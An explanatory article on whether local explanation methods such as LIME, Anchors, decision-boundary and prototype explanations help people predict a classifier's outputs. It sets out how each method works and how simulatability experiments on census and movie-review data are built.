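# Do LIME, Anchors and similar explanations help people predict what a model will do?

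## Predicting a model's output as a test of an explanation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples whose correct class (the true label) they already know, and the trained classifier, or model, then classifies new inputs. The properties of an input that the model uses are its features. A model can combine features in ways that no person could follow, so researchers have developed methods, such as LIME and Anchors, that produce an explanation for a single output. One way to test whether the explanations work is to show them to people and check whether those people can then predict what the model will do.

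Two classification tasks recur in this research. One uses the Adult data, which come from the 1994 US census. The data's page in the University of California, Irvine repository, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 records with 14 features, including age, type of employment and education. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to Grinnell College's *uci census codebook*, the true label is "50,000 or less" for 76% of the records.

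The other task is to classify short excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, with words as the features. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used 10,662 excerpts and a version of the Adult data with 15,682 records, and trained a neural network for each task. The census model classified 83.49% of its test records correctly, and the review model classified 80.93% of its test excerpts correctly.

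A model's output can differ from the true label. One of Hase and Bansal's review excerpts begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". Its true label is positive, but their model classified it as negative. The correct prediction of the model's output is therefore "negative", regardless of how the review reads.

### What a local explanation is for

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that help a person see how the parts of an input relate to the output. In its first example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu before she acts. Explanations can also help developers decide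 whether a model is fit for release, because a few explained predictions may reveal that it relies on something it should not, such as the patient's ID number.

These explanations are local, which means each one covers a single prediction and inputs close to it. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) explains why, using sentiment classification as an example. The vocabulary alone is too large for any short set of rules to classify sentences accurately, and words such as "not" add to the difficulty by changing the meaning of the words around them. A person cannot understand an accurate model as a whole, but may be able to understand how it behaves on one sentence and others close to it. The methods are also model-agnostic, because they need only a model's inputs and outputs, so developers can use them with any kind of model.

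A local explanation is less useful to somebody who wants to predict the model's output for other inputs. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) take a record from the Adult dataset for which the model's output is "50,000 or less". They write that a list of weighted features partly explains that output, but the reader cannot tell whether the same weights hold for other people in the data.

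### Simulatability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) defined simulatability as a person's ability to contemplate the whole model at once, and to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By this demanding standard, a model's size matters as much as its type, and Lipton notes that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may also fail. He put explanations of trained models in a separate category, since they may convey something useful without showing how the model works.

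In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed experiments including forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, in which participants have to anticipate the model's behaviour. They did not use the word "simulatability", but later researchers connected it to these tests. Hase and Bansal, for example, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that an explainability programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted a similar definition.

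The newer meaning of simulatability is much looser. Hase and Bansal's census model has two hidden layers of 50 units each, and the connections between those layers alone require 2,500 multiplications. Nobody will work through those by hand in a reasonable time, even with an explanation. Yet a person might predict the model's outputs quite well without knowing how it calculates them. Simulatability in this sense is a score, and researchers have computed it in different ways. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists. It counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas an earlier study had measured how far people's numerical estimates were from the model's output.

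Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, argue that people who think they know what a model will do, but are often wrong, can hardly claim to understand it. If an explanation is accurate and the reader has grasped it, the reader knows something about how the model responds to other inputs and should be able to predict its outputs correctly. Correct predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because people can also make them for reasons unrelated to the explanation. When predictions are wrong, it is hard to tell whether the explanation or the reader is at fault, because the score depends on both. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes) in which a human, or a language model acting as judge, has to make the prediction.

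### Forward simulation

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of forward simulation, the participant receives an input and an explanation and must state the model's output, regardless of the true label. With many methods this is too easy. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so the participant can simply read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. Their test has four phases:

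1. Participants study 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's outputs, but without explanations.
2. They put these examples away and predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now carry explanations.
4. They put the examples away again and repeat the predictions from phase 2.

The change in accuracy between phases 2 and 4 is the estimate of the explanations' effect. Some of that change may come from practice, since participants have studied the examples twice by phase 4.

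In an invented example, a participant in phase 3 sees a census record for a 26-year-old who has never married and has no capital gains or losses. The model outputs "50,000 or less", and the explanation is that it almost always does so for people who have never married and have no capital gains or losses. Ribeiro and colleagues obtained this rule from a model of the Adult data. In phase 4 the participant sees a 45-year-old with a doctorate who works 60 hours a week, has never married and has no capital gains or losses. The rule applies, so a participant who remembers it should answer "50,000 or less", even though common sense suggests a high income.

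### Counterfactual simulation

Here the participant starts with an input, the model's output for it and an explanation of that output. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted participants to say what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal supplied the change themselves, because open-ended answers are hard to collect in quantity. For each census record, their program picked one to three features at random and gave them new random values. Participants saw the original record, its true label, the model's output for it and the edited record, and predicted the output for the edited record. They then made predictions for the same pairs again, this time with an explanation of the model's output for the original record but not for the edited one.

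Suppose the original record describes a married person from the United States who works 50 hours a week, and the model's output is "over 50,000". The explanation is another rule from the *Anchors* work: for married people from the United States who work more than 45 hours, the output is almost always "over 50,000". If the edit changes only the person's education, the rule still applies and the participant should answer "over 50,000". If the edit cuts the working week to 30 hours, the rule no longer applies and the participant has to guess.

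A local explanation should be more likely to help in counterfactual simulation than in forward simulation, because the edited record stays close to the explained one and the participant does not have to remember anything. Researchers still use both tests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to the explanations that language models write for their own answers.

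### The true-label baseline

Suppose a model classifies 83% of census records correctly, roughly the accuracy of Hase and Bansal's network. A participant knows everyone's true income but nothing about the model, so she answers with the true label every time. Her answer matches the model's output whenever the model is right, which is 83 times in 100 records. A researcher who looked only at her score might conclude that she understands the model well.

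A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs removes this advantage. Among 100 such records, the true label equals the model's output 50 times, so she scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. Hase and Bansal went further and used equal numbers of all four combinations of label and output. A participant who gives the same answer every time then also scores 50%, as the following count for 100 records shows.

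| True income | Model's output | Records | Matches if the participant gives the true label | Matches if the participant always answers "50,000 or less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50,000 | Over 50,000 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Over 50,000 | 50,000 or less | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 50,000 or less | 50,000 or less | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 50,000 or less | Over 50,000 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Real participants know the true label only some of the time. Suppose the model is right on a share *a* of test records, a participant would be right about the true label on a share *k*, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. With two classes, her guess at the true label matches the model's output when both are right or both are wrong, so her expected score is *ak* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*). This is about 76% for *a* = 0.83 and *k* = 0.9, and 50% for *a* = 0.5, whatever the value of *k*.

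The assumption may well be false, since people and models can get the same records wrong. If the participant is right about 90% of the records that the model gets right, but only 60% of those it gets wrong, she scores 65% on the balanced set by giving her own answers, without any insight into the model. Researchers therefore need to balance the set and also measure how well participants predict the model before they see any explanations. For counterfactual simulation, Hase and Bansal also sampled the edits so that the output had a 50% chance of staying the same. A participant who always answers "no change" then scores about 50%.

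### Trust, liking and better decisions

Many studies of explanations measure something other than prediction, often trust, which can mean several things. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably after release. Lipton adds the ease a person may feel with a familiar model, and the willingness to hand over control. A person can have any of these without being able to predict the model's next output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones.

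In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, participants looked at 24 pictures of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In another experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice, and 63% of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Yet when the advice was wrong, participants reached the correct answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredients, a difference that the prediction scores had not shown.

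The 64% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers displayed the true fat content during the prediction task. The AI made errors on a quarter of the questions. If each error led to a wrong decision, a participant who ignored the explanations and answered from the displayed fat content would have scored 75%.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap between predicting a model and using it well. Across four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same model predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model, but they did not follow its predictions more closely,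 even though these were more accurate than their own estimates. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment. Participants saw a complete linear model rather than explanations of single outputs, so the result does not directly apply to LIME or Anchors.

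## How the tested explanations are made

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME and Anchors already existed. Two others, decision-boundary and prototype explanations, are adaptations of methods from image recognition. The fifth is a composite display of the other four.

LIME, Anchors and the decision-boundary method all begin by making many edited copies of the input (perturbations) and running the model on each one to see how the output changes. LIME turns the results into a list of weighted features, Anchors into an if-then rule, and the decision-boundary method into a series of edits. Prototype explanations come from a special type of neural network.

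### LIME

LIME approximates the model's behaviour around one input with a weighted sum of features. These features have to make sense to a person, so they may differ from the ones the model uses. A text model often works with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, but LIME records only whether each word of the original text is present (1) or missing (0) in an altered copy. For a census record, it sorts numbers such as age into ranges and records whether a copy keeps the original value of each feature.

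Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the released code does with a text. Combined with the account in the original paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, the steps are:

1. Make the copies, 5,000 by default. For each copy, LIME picks at random how many of the text's distinct words to remove, chooses that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them.
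2. Run the model on each copy and record the probability it gives to a class, such as "positive".
3. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
4. Choose the *K* features that best account for the recorded probabilities.
5. Fit a number to each of these features, so that the sum comes as close as possible to the model's probabilities, especially for the copies with high weights.

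Ribeiro and colleagues express all this as one optimisation problem. Let *f* be the model, *x* the input, *g* a candidate explanation from a set *G* of simple formulas, and πₓ(z) the closeness of a copy *z* to *x*. The explanation ξ(x) is then

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where "argmin" means the *g* that makes the expression in brackets smallest. *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the model's outputs near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. For *L*, LIME uses a weighted squared loss, with a sum over all the copies:

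L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes the copy. Suppose the model gives a copy a probability of 0.7 and the formula gives 0.5, so the squared error is 0.04. If the copy has a weight of 0.9, it adds 0.036 to the loss, but with a weight of 0.02 it adds only 0.0008. The formula can therefore be quite wrong about distant copies, which have low weights, without adding much to the loss.

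The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ, the width, controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Mardaoui and Garreau show that in the released text code, the weight depends only on the share of distinct words missing from a copy. For a review with 20 distinct words, at the default width, a copy missing 4 of them gets a weight of 0.91, a copy missing 10 gets 0.50, and a copy missing 18 gets 0.02. "Local" is therefore fairly broad, since about half of the copies lack at least half of the words, and many of those still noticeably affect the result.

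The complexity term Ω is zero if the formula uses at most *K* features and infinite if it uses more, which rules out long explanations. An exact search for the best *K* features would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the numbers for less useful features to zero. It then fits the remaining numbers by least squares. Hase and Bansal set *K* to 5. The calculation is quick for many models. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

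LIME works well on models simple enough to check. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features on average. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for a linear text model, the weight LIME gives a word approximately matches the word's contribution. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a neural network. If a model's behaviour is far from linear even near the input, no weighted sum may describe it accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can measure how well the formula fits the copies, and that a developer could show readers this measure. Hase and Bansal's participants saw the features and their weights, the baseline, the sum of the weights and the predicted output, but no measure of fit.

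### A LIME explanation of one review

The review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys" appears in Hase and Bansal's test interface with a LIME explanation. It continues "doing what they do best - being teenagers". The explanation begins with a baseline of 0.54, which is the formula's estimate for a copy without any of the five selected words. The weights then raise or lower it:

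| Word | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| (baseline) | | 0.54 |
| look | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| best | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| teenagers | −0.08 | 0.71 |
| they | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| cynical | −0.18 | 0.41 |

The weights add up to −0.13, so LIME's estimate of the probability that the model gives to "positive" is 0.54 − 0.13 = 0.41. This is below 0.5, so the predicted output is "negative", which matches the model's actual output.

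A reader can also use the numbers to work out what would happen without a given word. Removing "cynical" raises the total to 0.59, which makes the predicted output positive. Removing "they" also makes it positive, at 0.53, although few people would expect that word to matter in a film review. Removing "teenagers" gives 0.49, which is still negative. LIME was limited to five words, so the other words, including "serious", don't affect the total, though the model may still use them.

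In another example from the interface, one word accounts for nearly all of the difference between the baseline of 0.58 and the total of 0.14. The review praises a film's humour and adds that its maker "has actually bothered to construct a real story this time". "Bothered" has a weight of −0.44, and the other four weights are all between −0.08 and 0.08.

### Anchors

An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and under which the model's output almost always stays the same. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues' *Anchors*, a model classifies the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". If the other words change but these two remain, the output should stay positive at least 95% of the time.

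To state this exactly, let A(z) = 1 if a copy *z* meets all the conditions of rule *A*, and 0 otherwise. D is the distribution from which the program draws copies, and D(z|A) is the same distribution restricted to copies that meet the conditions. The rule's precision is the share of those copies that get the same output as the original:

prec(A) = E over z from D(z|A) of [ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ]

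A rule *A* is an anchor for an input *x* if it applies to *x*, written A(x) = 1, and its precision, prec(A), is at least τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, so the model's output must stay the same for at least 95% of copies. Because the program cannot run the model on every possible copy, it estimates the precision from a sample and requires 95% confidence that the precision reaches τ: P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05.

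Many rules may pass. A rule that repeats every detail of the input always passes but applies to almost nothing else, so Anchors looks for the passing rule with the highest coverage. Coverage is the share of all copies that meet the rule's conditions: cov(A) = E over z from D(z) of A(z).

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the program builds them up one condition at a time:

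1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everything.
2. Create candidates by adding one more condition to each rule kept so far. Every condition has to be true of the input.
3. Estimate the precision of the candidates and keep the ten best.
4. If any of these meets the precision condition, store the one with the highest coverage. From then on, drop any candidate whose coverage is no higher, since further conditions can only reduce it.
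5. Return to step 2 until no candidates remain.

Anchors uses a beam search, which keeps several candidates in each round. A search that kept only the best candidate could not undo a poor early choice. Suppose the output stays positive for 60% of copies that contain "not" and 30% of those that contain "bad". Neither word is an anchor by itself, and "bad" looks especially unpromising. But the output might stay positive for 98% of copies that contain both, because "not" reverses the meaning of "bad".

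Step 3 takes most of the computation, because each new copy requires another run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this step as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and tries to find the best one in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. To play it, the program draws one copy that meets the rule and runs the model on it. The play counts as a win if the output is the same as for the original.

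An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, chooses which rule to sample next. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the precision of every candidate. The version that looks for a single best rule repeatedly samples from the candidate with the highest average so far and from whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the first's lower bound. Clearly inferior rules receive few samples. If 0.95 lies between the chosen rule's bounds, the program keeps sampling until it can determine whether the rule is an anchor. Each explanation took Ribeiro and colleagues between a few seconds and a few minutes.

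### Short and long anchors

The rule "not, bad" has two conditions and is easy to remember. Other anchors are much less convenient. Ribeiro and colleagues show one for a census record of a man aged between 28 and 37, a married high-school graduate with a blue-collar job. The model predicted an income above $50,000, but only with a probability of 0.57. The record lists 12 features, and the anchor contains nine of them:

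- country is the United States
- capital loss is low
- race is white
- relationship is husband
- marital status is married
- age is over 28 and at most 37
- sex is male
- education is high-school graduate
- occupation is blue-collar

The rule leaves only the type of employer, the capital gains and the working hours free to vary. The record lies close to the model's decision boundary, where the output switches from one class to the other. Almost any change to the record reverses the output, so a rule has to fix nearly everything to reach 95%. A reader can conclude that the case was close, but the rule will rarely apply to anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a LIME explanation may be more useful for such a record.

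At least three of the nine conditions overlap, since a husband is normally both married and male. This may be due to how Anchors makes copies of census records. It keeps the values in the rule fixed and takes the rest from another record, so some copies may describe a husband who is female or has never married. The model still produces an output for these copies, and the rule has to account for it.

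Many predictions are further from the model's decision boundary and allow broader rules. With an earlier version of the method, Ribeiro and colleagues found two simple anchors that together applied to 65% of inputs in the Adult data. A developer can also influence the length of the rules by changing the precision threshold. In an experiment with 100 test inputs, *ReasonX* (2026) found that requiring higher precision made anchors longer and reduced their coverage.

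### Perturbation distributions

The figures in a LIME or Anchors explanation depend on the perturbation distribution, the procedure for making the copies. This procedure varies between methods, and sometimes between a paper and its code. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) examined the released Anchors code for text as it stood in February 2023. By default, the code gave each word outside the rule a one-half chance of being replaced by a meaningless placeholder. The 2018 Anchors paper instead describes replacing words with similar ones.

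| Method | Copies of a text | Copies of a census record |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Delete random words wherever they occur | Keep some values and replace others, for example with random draws |
| Anchors, as in the 2018 paper | Keep the words in the rule and swap others for similar words of the same part of speech | Keep the values in the rule and take the rest from the data, a whole row at a time |
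| Anchors, default code in 2023 | Keep the words in the rule and replace about half of the others with a placeholder | (Lopardo and colleagues studied only text) |
| Decision boundary | Swap some words for others with similar embeddings | Give random new values to a few features |

Coverage can take a lot of computation to measure, so by default the program looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough, on the assumption that short rules tend to apply more widely. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of a positive restaurant review whose anchor is "great, not, bad, fine". The anchor has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, which by their definition means that 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words.

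A precision of 0.97 applies only to copies made in the same way. Text with half its words missing does not resemble a real review, and Lopardo and colleagues note that such unrealistic samples can fool a classifier. An anchor that meets the 95% threshold may therefore hold for fewer than 95% of the real reviews in a forward simulation test.

LIME's explanations also depend on the width σ, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, LIME's explanation showed the word "came" counting against the class at a small width and for it at larger widths, including the default. Because LIME chooses the copies at random, repeated runs on the same input can also give noticeably different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this among LIME's known problems.

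Other methods that assign weights to features make their own assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that the weights have meaning only relative to those assumptions. They cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Two explanations can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, because they measure slightly different things about the model.

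### Decision-boundary explanations

A decision-boundary explanation shows a reader how to get from the input to a similar one with the opposite output. Hase and Bansal's program first draws 10,000 perturbations and discards those that leave the output unchanged. From the rest, it selects the one closest to the original, according to the distance

d(x₁, x₂) = number of features that differ + ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

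The second term is the squared distance between the network's internal representations of the two inputs. The program chooses the input with the fewest edits, and this term is small enough that it only breaks ties. Hase and Bansal classify the method as one that works with any model. The tie-breaker does depend on the network's internal representations, but a developer could replace it with a distance that does not.

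Hase and Bansal perturb text by swapping words for neighbours in a standard set of word embeddings, with closer neighbours more likely to be chosen. They change only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions. They give census records the same random edits as in their counterfactual simulation test, which also used these word swaps for reviews.

The program then arranges the edits in a path. At each step, it makes the remaining edit that least changes the evidence margin, which is the score for the positive class minus the score for the negative class. The reader sees the original input, the steps and the margin after each one. If there are more than four steps, only the last four appear.

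Here is an invented path for a census record, with "over 50,000" as the positive class:

| Step | Edit | Evidence margin | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | | −2.0 | 50,000 or less |
| 1 | Working week from 40 to 50 hours | −1.7 | 50,000 or less |
| 2 | Education from high school to bachelor's degree | −1.0 | 50,000 or less |
| 3 | Marital status from never married to married | +0.6 | Over 50,000 |

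Marriage comes last because it has the largest effect, but changing it alone might not change the output. If its effect of 1.6 were the same for the original record, it would only raise the margin to −0.4, which is not enough to change the output. In a neural network, the effect could be larger or smaller before the other edits, and the path does not show which.

The path also doesn't show how far the original is from the boundary in other directions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) distinguish between strong and weak counterfactuals in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. A strong counterfactual is the nearest possible input with the opposite output, so a reader knows that every closer input gets the same output as the original. A weak one is any input with the opposite output. Hase and Bansal's program picks the nearest one from 10,000 random samples,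 a tiny fraction of the possible edits to a sentence. It may therefore miss a closer one, so the reader can't assume that all closer inputs get the same output as the original.

### Prototype explanations

A prototype explanation compares the input with a known case that the model treats as similar. In Hase and Bansal's study, one input was a review that begins "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". Its explanation was another review, which calls a film not great but "a perfectly acceptable widget". The explanation also marked the words "but" and "funny" as important to the similarity.

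The model behind these explanations is a neural network with a special final layer. The earlier layers, *g*, turn each input into a point in an internal space. The network also stores a set P(c) of points for each class *c*, the prototypes. There are 40 per class in the review model and 20 per class in the census model. The score for a class is the input's similarity to the closest prototype of that class:

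f(x)_c = max over p in P(c) of a(g(x), p), where a(g(x), p) = exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)

The similarity is 1 if the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the squared distance from a review to the nearest positive prototype is 0.5 and to the nearest negative one is 0.9, the scores are about 0.61 and 0.41, and the output is positive. The other prototypes have no influence, even if many negative ones are only slightly further away. Hase and Bansal took the maximum similarity so that a single case could serve as the explanation.

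Participants saw the score for the predicted class, the closest prototype and up to six important features. To find the importance of a word, the program sets its embedding to zero and measures how much the score drops. A census record cannot have a blank for education, so the program instead estimates which values are likely for a person with the same other features, averages the model's output over those values and subtracts that average from the actual output. If the score is 0.8 for a woman with a doctorate and would average 0.6 over the likely levels of education, her doctorate has an importance of 0.2. The program leaves out features whose importance is below a small threshold, so some explanations consist of a prototype without any marked features.

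The prototype method is itself a neural network, so it is not model-agnostic like LIME and Anchors. A developer who already has a model has to train a new network, whose outputs may differ from the original's. Hase and Bansal reused the earlier layers of their original networks and replaced the last one. On reviews, the prototype network was about as accurate as the original, classifying 80.64% of test excerpts correctly. On census records, it was slightly less accurate than the original, at 81.90%.

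### The composite display

The composite display shows a LIME explanation, an anchor, a decision-boundary explanation and a prototype for the same input. Hase and Bansal expected the four to complement each other because each approaches the model's behaviour differently. To save space, the display shows only the last step of the decision-boundary path, with the full set of changes that reverses the output.

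Hase and Bansal also had to adjust the prototypes for the composite display, because its other three parts explain the original model. They copied that model's earlier layers and kept them fixed while training the prototype layer. The prototypes therefore reflect how the original model represents its inputs, but they belong to a separate classifier whose output can differ from the original model's.

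### What a reader can infer about a new input

To predict the output for a new input, a reader needs to know whether an explanation still applies to that input. Anchors make this clearest, but an anchor gives no information about an input that fails any of its conditions.

A condition is sufficient for an output if the model always gives that output when the condition holds, and necessary if the model never gives that output without it. An anchor is approximately sufficient but need not be necessary, so readers can't infer that the model will give the opposite output when the condition fails. For example, "never married and no capital gains or losses" may be enough for the output "50,000 or less", but a married person with little education may well get the same output for other reasons.

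Even when an anchor's conditions hold, a precision of 0.95 allows for exceptions and does not show where they are. Günther and colleagues examined how much can be concluded from such an anchor in the worst case. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of functions that the model could be, so that the remaining functions are measurably less able to fit random labels. Anchors with a precision below 1 are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because such a tree can have exceptions at whatever inputs a reader might ask about, in regions so small that they barely affect the precision. If the tree's depth is limited, anchors become informative. Anchors may still be useful for trained models, which seldom have exceptions arranged this way, but a reader has to assume some regularity in the model that the anchor does not establish.

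A decision-boundary explanation is closer to a necessary condition. It shows that, with everything else unchanged, the output depended on at least one of the original values that the path changes. If a new input differs from the original by exactly those edits, the model will give the opposite output. If it has only some of the edits, or different replacement values, the reader has to guess the output.

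A reader can apply LIME's weights to any input that contains some of the same words or values, but the explanation does not show where the weights stop being accurate. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues call this unclear coverage. They show LIME explanations for two short reviews, one with "not bad" and one with "not good". In the first, "not" has a positive weight. Someone who applied that weight to the second review would get the word's effect backwards, even though each explanation is accurate for its own sentence. When Ribeiro and colleagues wrote programs to imitate people who use LIME, they had to invent a rule for when such a person would apply an explanation, because LIME does not supply one.

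Small edits can also cause difficulties. The counterfactual test replaces both adjectives in the review about teenage boys, which becomes "a crass and deliberate look". LIME's total without "cynical" is 0.59, which suggests a positive output, but that total is for a review with the word removed, not replaced by "crass". If "crass" affects the model much as "cynical" does, the total stays near 0.41 and the output is negative. The participant has to decide which output is more likely from her own sense of the words. The other review in the interface is easier, because the edit only changes "recognizably" to "intimately". Removing "recognizably" lowers the total from 0.14 to 0.06, so "intimately" would need a weight of more than 0.44 to make the output positive.

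A reader given a prototype has to judge whether a new input resembles it in the same way as the explained input did. The network measures resemblance as distance in its internal space, which the reader cannot see. Two reviews may share a topic and tone but lie far apart in that space. Even if the new review is close to the prototype shown, it may be closer to a prototype of the other class, which the explanation does not show.

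## The case that local explanations help

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue that people can understand a complex model one piece at a time. A developer could instead use a short set of rules as the model to make its outputs predictable, but in the Anchors paper Ribeiro and colleagues argue that such models rarely suit text or images and may not be accurate enough. A developer could also train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the complex one. But the simple model misses some of what the complex one does, and readers can't tell where, so they may draw false conclusions.

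A local explanation can be both short and accurate because it covers only part of the model's behavior. One of the models in the Anchors paper combines 400 decision trees to predict whether a loan will be bad, meaning paid late or defaulted on. For one applicant, the anchor is a credit score of 649 or lower, and the model almost always predicts a bad loan when this condition holds. For another, the anchor is a score between 649 and 699 and a loan of $5,400 to $10,000, and the model predicts a good loan. Nobody could follow 400 trees, but a person who knows the first rule can predict the output for nearly every applicant with a score of 649 or lower.

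### The argument from clear coverage

In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues divide the question of whether people can predict a model into three parts: user coverage, user precision and the effort predicting takes. User coverage is the share of inputs for which a person makes a prediction instead of answering "I don't know". User precision is the share of those predictions that are correct. Both differ from the coverage and precision of an anchor, which a program calculates without a human reader.

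Ribeiro and colleagues require high user precision but accept low user coverage. A person who knows she cannot predict an output can look for another explanation or run the model, but a person who is confident and wrong has no reason to do either.

LIME makes this kind of mistake easy, because its explanations do not show where they stop applying. With an anchor, the reader only has to check a few conditions. One anchor for a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested has three conditions: no prior offences, no prison violations and a crime that was not against property. If all three hold, the model almost always predicts "not rearrested". If the crime was a burglary, the rule does not apply and the reader should answer "I don't know". Ribeiro and colleagues claim that this design "virtually guarantees correct understanding".

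Explanations can help most when a model behaves unexpectedly. In another example from the Anchors paper, a program answers questions about a photograph of a dog. It answers "dog" when asked what animal is in the picture, and the anchor for that answer is the word "what". The program also answers "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" Someone relying on common sense would expect a type of floor, but a reader who had seen the anchor would predict "dog".

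### Choosing and improving classifiers with LIME

The LIME paper contains three experiments with people, two on text and one on images. None of them had participants predict a model's outputs.

In the first, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of its test posts correctly, partly by relying on words with no connection to religion. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. They then trained a second classifier on posts from which they had removed many such words, and it scored only 88.6% on the test posts. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, however, the second classifier scored 69.0% and the original scored 57.3%, so anyone who relied on test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier.

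People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. They saw six documents with explanations from both classifiers side by side, each at most six words long. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler "greedy" method, which keeps removing the most influential word until the output changes. The documents were chosen either at random or by submodular pick, an algorithm that looks for a small set of documents whose explanations together include as many of the important words as possible.

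Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. Ribeiro (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, his dissertation, gives the share who chose the better classifier:

| Explanations | Random documents | Documents from submodular pick |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy method | 68% | 80% |
| LIME | 75% | 89% |

All four results are well above the 50% that guessing would produce. Most participants said they decided based on which classifier used more meaningful words. The selection of documents mattered at least as much as the explanation method, since submodular pick added 12 to 14 percentage points and LIME added 7 to 9. With 100 people in each group, a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance. No group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations added to the text itself.

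The second experiment started from the worse classifier. Ten participants each saw ten documents, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues removed those words and retrained the classifier separately for each participant, which gave ten new versions. Five more people then worked on each version, and five on each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers after the third round. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants knew nothing about machine learning and had never seen those pages. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. When submodular pick chose the documents, participants removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of these.

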